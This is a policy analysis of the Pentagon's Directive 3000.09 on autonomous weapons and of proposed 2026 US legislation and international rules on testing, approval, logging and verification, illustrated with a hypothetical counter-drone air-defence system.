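The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets out the most detailed public rules on testing autonomous weapons. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The air-defence system is semi-autonomous because its operator approves every shot. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms.

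Both kinds of weapon must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing, whichever purchasing procedure the military uses. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must also finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

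The directive does not quantify "sufficient". It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. The directive sets no thresholds itself, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing test metrics and research priorities, including work to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

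After the first operational tests, any change to the weapon needs appropriate testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office can also order new tests of the whole system if an update changes the state transition matrix, which lists which operating states can follow which. The base's system might have four states: searching, tracking, awaiting approval and firing. An update that let it go straight from tracking to firing would change the matrix.

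Retraining the classifier would not change the four states or the matrix, even if the new model mislabelled twice as many helicopters. Testers would then have to rely on the general rule about safety features, which would protect helicopter crews only if someone had listed "recognises helicopters" as a critical safety feature.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI with new data. Rapid reprogramming is useful against an enemy who changes drones, but it conflicts with thorough retesting. If each fix needs 300 helicopter flights without a false alarm, and one flight takes ten minutes, the team must fly for 50 hours before releasing it.

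The directive covers records in much less detail. The department's "traceable" ethical principle requires auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The operational test office sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. But the directive does not specify what a weapon must log or how long the military must keep the log, so a programme could document its training data well and still have no record of what an operator saw before a shot.

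### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that test plans exist at the first stage and that realistic tests have taken place by the second. Each stage also requires a legal review, which is preliminary at the first. For versions of the air-defence system, the exemptions work out like this:

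| How the system works | Category | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every shot, and it has no automatic mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It fires at attacking drones by itself to protect a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it is there to stop sudden or mass attacks |
| It does the same at a radar station with nobody inside | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
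| It fires by itself and nobody can step in | Autonomous | Yes |

Exempt weapons still need testing, and officials must document why each weapon is exempt. A weapon with senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the required approval by three senior officials. The waiver clause does not cover the section on testing or the separate duty to conduct legal reviews, so on paper both still apply.

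Sometimes only a software setting or an order makes a weapon semi-autonomous rather than autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that militaries field some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Its example is a family of drones made by the American company Anduril; human operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack. A commander who switched such a weapon to automatic without approval would breach the directive. An auditor would probably notice only if the log recorded the mode, which the directive does not specifically require.

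The definition of a target causes a similar problem. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. In an example from Just Security, a drone swarm sets out to attack a formation, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then attack them one by one. Either way, the log should store the place, time and description of the group the operator selected. Otherwise nobody can compare it with what the swarm attacked.

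The public knows little about how the approvals work in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was keeping quiet about them. The Pentagon was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

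On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one internally. The 2023 text is the latest public version, and any changes to it are not publicly known.

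The memorandum gives some idea of the intended direction. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. These methods could matter more for the base than new definitions, because buyers could use them to compare different makers' results. But officials have to publish them only "where appropriate".

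Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with records because, as long as someone checks, a maker could no longer send the base a new classifier under an old version number.

Supporters of a quick update argue that AI is changing too fast for a delay. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the previous update in 2022, was not very worried about a new one, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He said the existing text was already written to adapt to new technology, which is also an argument against rushing to replace it.

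Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by restricting American bases or flights. An adversary could therefore try to cause such an incident. He asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and wanted answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

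Gallego had not seen the text he objected to, so his letter cannot show that the update is unsafe. But he makes a good point about deliberate incidents, which ordinary error rates do not cover. An enemy could fly a drone close behind a local police helicopter so that the base shoots the helicopter down. If the host government then closed the base, the enemy would have achieved something its drone attacks had not. Test teams playing the enemy should therefore try to make the system hit the wrong target as well as try to get past it.

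A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the 2023 directive does not require this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, in some cases after senior approval. If the department wants a person to approve every shot, it could add that requirement to the update.

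Which barriers the Pentagon removes also matters. Dropping one of three signatures saves time and loses little evidence, but without the night flights, the Pentagon would not have the evidence they provide. Abolishing senior approval would save no time for the base's system, which is already exempt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth has separately issued guidance to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

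The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and start operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials were to discuss powers over acquisition with Congress by the end of December. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and arranging legal reviews, and treats other combatant commands mainly as users. If the new command buys its own weapons, the directive should give it the same testing and review duties.

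### The Coons-Reed bill

On 8 June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would put much of the directive into law. The Pentagon's leaders can change the directive themselves, but changing the law would take another act of Congress. The bill would also make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

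The under secretary for research and engineering, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would review each autonomous weapon before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The reviews would also cover AI capabilities that are not autonomous weapons. The operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies. This is a large task for an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

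Each verification would last three years, which is better than an approval with no end date, but it would also cover a "substantially similar variant". A maker that retrains its classifier every month would produce 36 versions in that time, each similar to the one before, and the last could be very different from the first. The bill should require officials to compare each version with the one they reviewed.

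The bill also tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive leaves vague. It creates two levels based on the risk to life if a weapon fails, one for little or no risk and one for moderate or high risk. The levels do not specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon, and the bill attaches no extra duty to the higher level for weapons.

The bill's exemptions are broader than the directive's. Operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or mass attacks would not need the review, even if they were not defending a staffed base. The test office's new duty would not cover them either, because it applies only to systems subject to the bill's general policy.

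Read literally, the bill would require a review for the version of the base's system whose operator approves every shot. That version is not an autonomous weapon under the bill, but its classifier is an AI capability. The version that fires by itself would be exempt, which is backwards. A lawyer could argue that the classifier inside the exempt version still needs its own review, and Congress should settle this in the text. The directive would meanwhile continue to require tests of both versions.

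Another exemption covers weapons that nobody continuously monitors, if the defense secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. This is the right comparison, but it requires a lot of evidence. Suppose the supervised weapon hits a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements and the unsupervised one once in 2,000. Testers would need about 47,000 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at 95 percent confidence.

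The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The bill calls this waiver temporary but sets no maximum length. Until 2037, Congress would receive an annual report on how the Pentagon applies the law, but the bill does not require the report to include test results.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text would also require systems to record "target selection data and logic". The text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, such as a refused shot at a helicopter. These two provisions, which are not in the original Coons-Reed bill, would be the most valuable part of the text for investigators.

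The committee's text was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of that date, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons used against small drones. These weapons closely resemble the system at the base.

### Allies, summits and the United Nations

Outside the United States, most rules on military AI are shorter and less specific. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021. Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI, in November 2024. In 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 states have endorsed. Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced further declarations. A UN expert group in Geneva has been drafting elements of a possible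 agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

| Rule or text | Testing | Reports and records | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Implied by the review; no method | No duty to publish | Binding on member states |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests and retests; no error limits | Auditable methods and data; no list of events to log | Binding inside the Pentagon |
| Senate committee text | Similar tests, set in law | Target-selection records; incident repository | Proposed |
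| NATO principles | Testing within defined uses, throughout the system's life | Traceability through review methods and procedures | Voluntary |
| JSP 936 | Verification and validation throughout the system's life | Documented risk assessments; named responsible officers | Binding inside the British ministry |
| Political Declaration | Rigorous testing within defined uses; checks on systems that keep learning | Methods and documentation that a state's own defence staff can audit | Voluntary |
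| UN group's draft, 2025 | Legal reviews and testing | Investigation of suspected violations | Proposed |
| REAIM declarations | Risk assessment and testing in general terms | Some sharing of information about national oversight | Voluntary |
| China's position papers | Human control and reliability; no public metrics | No public requirements | Stated position |
| IEEE defence framework, 2024 | Guidance on human decisions at each stage of a system's life | Guidance on documenting those decisions | Voluntary |

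None of these texts sets a required recall, false-alarm rate or number of trials. They could at least require each programme to set its own figures before testing.

NATO has come closest to a shared check. In 2022 it set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which began work on a certification standard for responsible AI and hoped to finish it by the end of 2023. NATO does not appear to have published a finished standard. To help an ally decide whether to fly helicopters near the base, a certificate would need to name the software version and the test conditions. Confirming only that the maker followed NATO's six principles would be of little use.

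The Political Declaration calls for methods that are auditable by a state's "relevant defense personnel", a group that excludes allies, legislators and the families of victims. A state could follow it fully without showing a test report to anyone outside its defence ministry.

The UN group works by consensus, so one state can block a text. According to Just Security, the UN's New Agenda for Peace sought a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and disagreement over definitions is an important reason there isn't one. China's 2022 proposal to the group, for example, described "unacceptable" weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, adding an off switch would exempt it, even if its classifier performs badly.

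Support for the summit declarations has weakened too. About 60 states endorsed the 2024 Seoul declaration, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in Spain signed its successor. The United States and China both declined to sign.

### Sharing test methods with rivals

Rival states have a reason to care how well the other side tests its weapons. If a Chinese air-defence system mistook an American patrol aircraft for a missile, the mistake could start a war that neither government wanted. In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed ways to reduce this risk, including exchanging good practice on testing, marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of agreed areas, and making an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled the agreement on the 1972 deal between the United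 States and the Soviet Union on encounters at sea.

Some test methods are harmless for rival states to share, and others are risky. Both sides gain if engineers share a way to check that a weapon stops when its radio link fails. But a method for finding the weather in which a classifier misses drones would help a rival build a better weapon, and might reveal what worries the state that shared it. States could start by sharing methods for testing fail-safes and the recognition of civilian aircraft.

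Checking that a rival follows the rules is much harder. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and watch the other side destroy them, but a gun that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not. Even if inspectors saw the gun wait in all 300 engagements they watched, the owner could install different software an hour after they left. Scharre and Megan Lamberth discussed this problem in a 2022 CNAS report on arms control for AI.

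A cryptographic fingerprint could solve part of the problem. The owner would give inspectors the fingerprint of the approved software, and at a later visit they could check that the gun still produced the same one, without reading the code. But they would have to trust that this fingerprint came from the gun's real software and that the owner had no second version ready for wartime. They would also need repeated access to a weapon that its owner has strong reasons to hide.

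Rules about visible behaviour are more practical. If two navies agree to keep autonomous boats out of a strait, each can check the other's compliance by radar, without inspecting the boats' computers. Such a rule limits the harm if the boats were poorly tested, though it does not show how well anyone tested them.

Allies can go further, because they already share secrets and often buy the same equipment. NATO members could agree on one format for test reports, watch each other's trials and repeat a sample of them. Two allies with the same version of the classifier could each test it with 150 helicopter flights and pool the results. If there were no false alarms, and the flights were independent and matched real conditions, the 300 flights would support an upper limit of 1 percent on the false-alarm rate, and each ally would have flown half as many as it would need alone.
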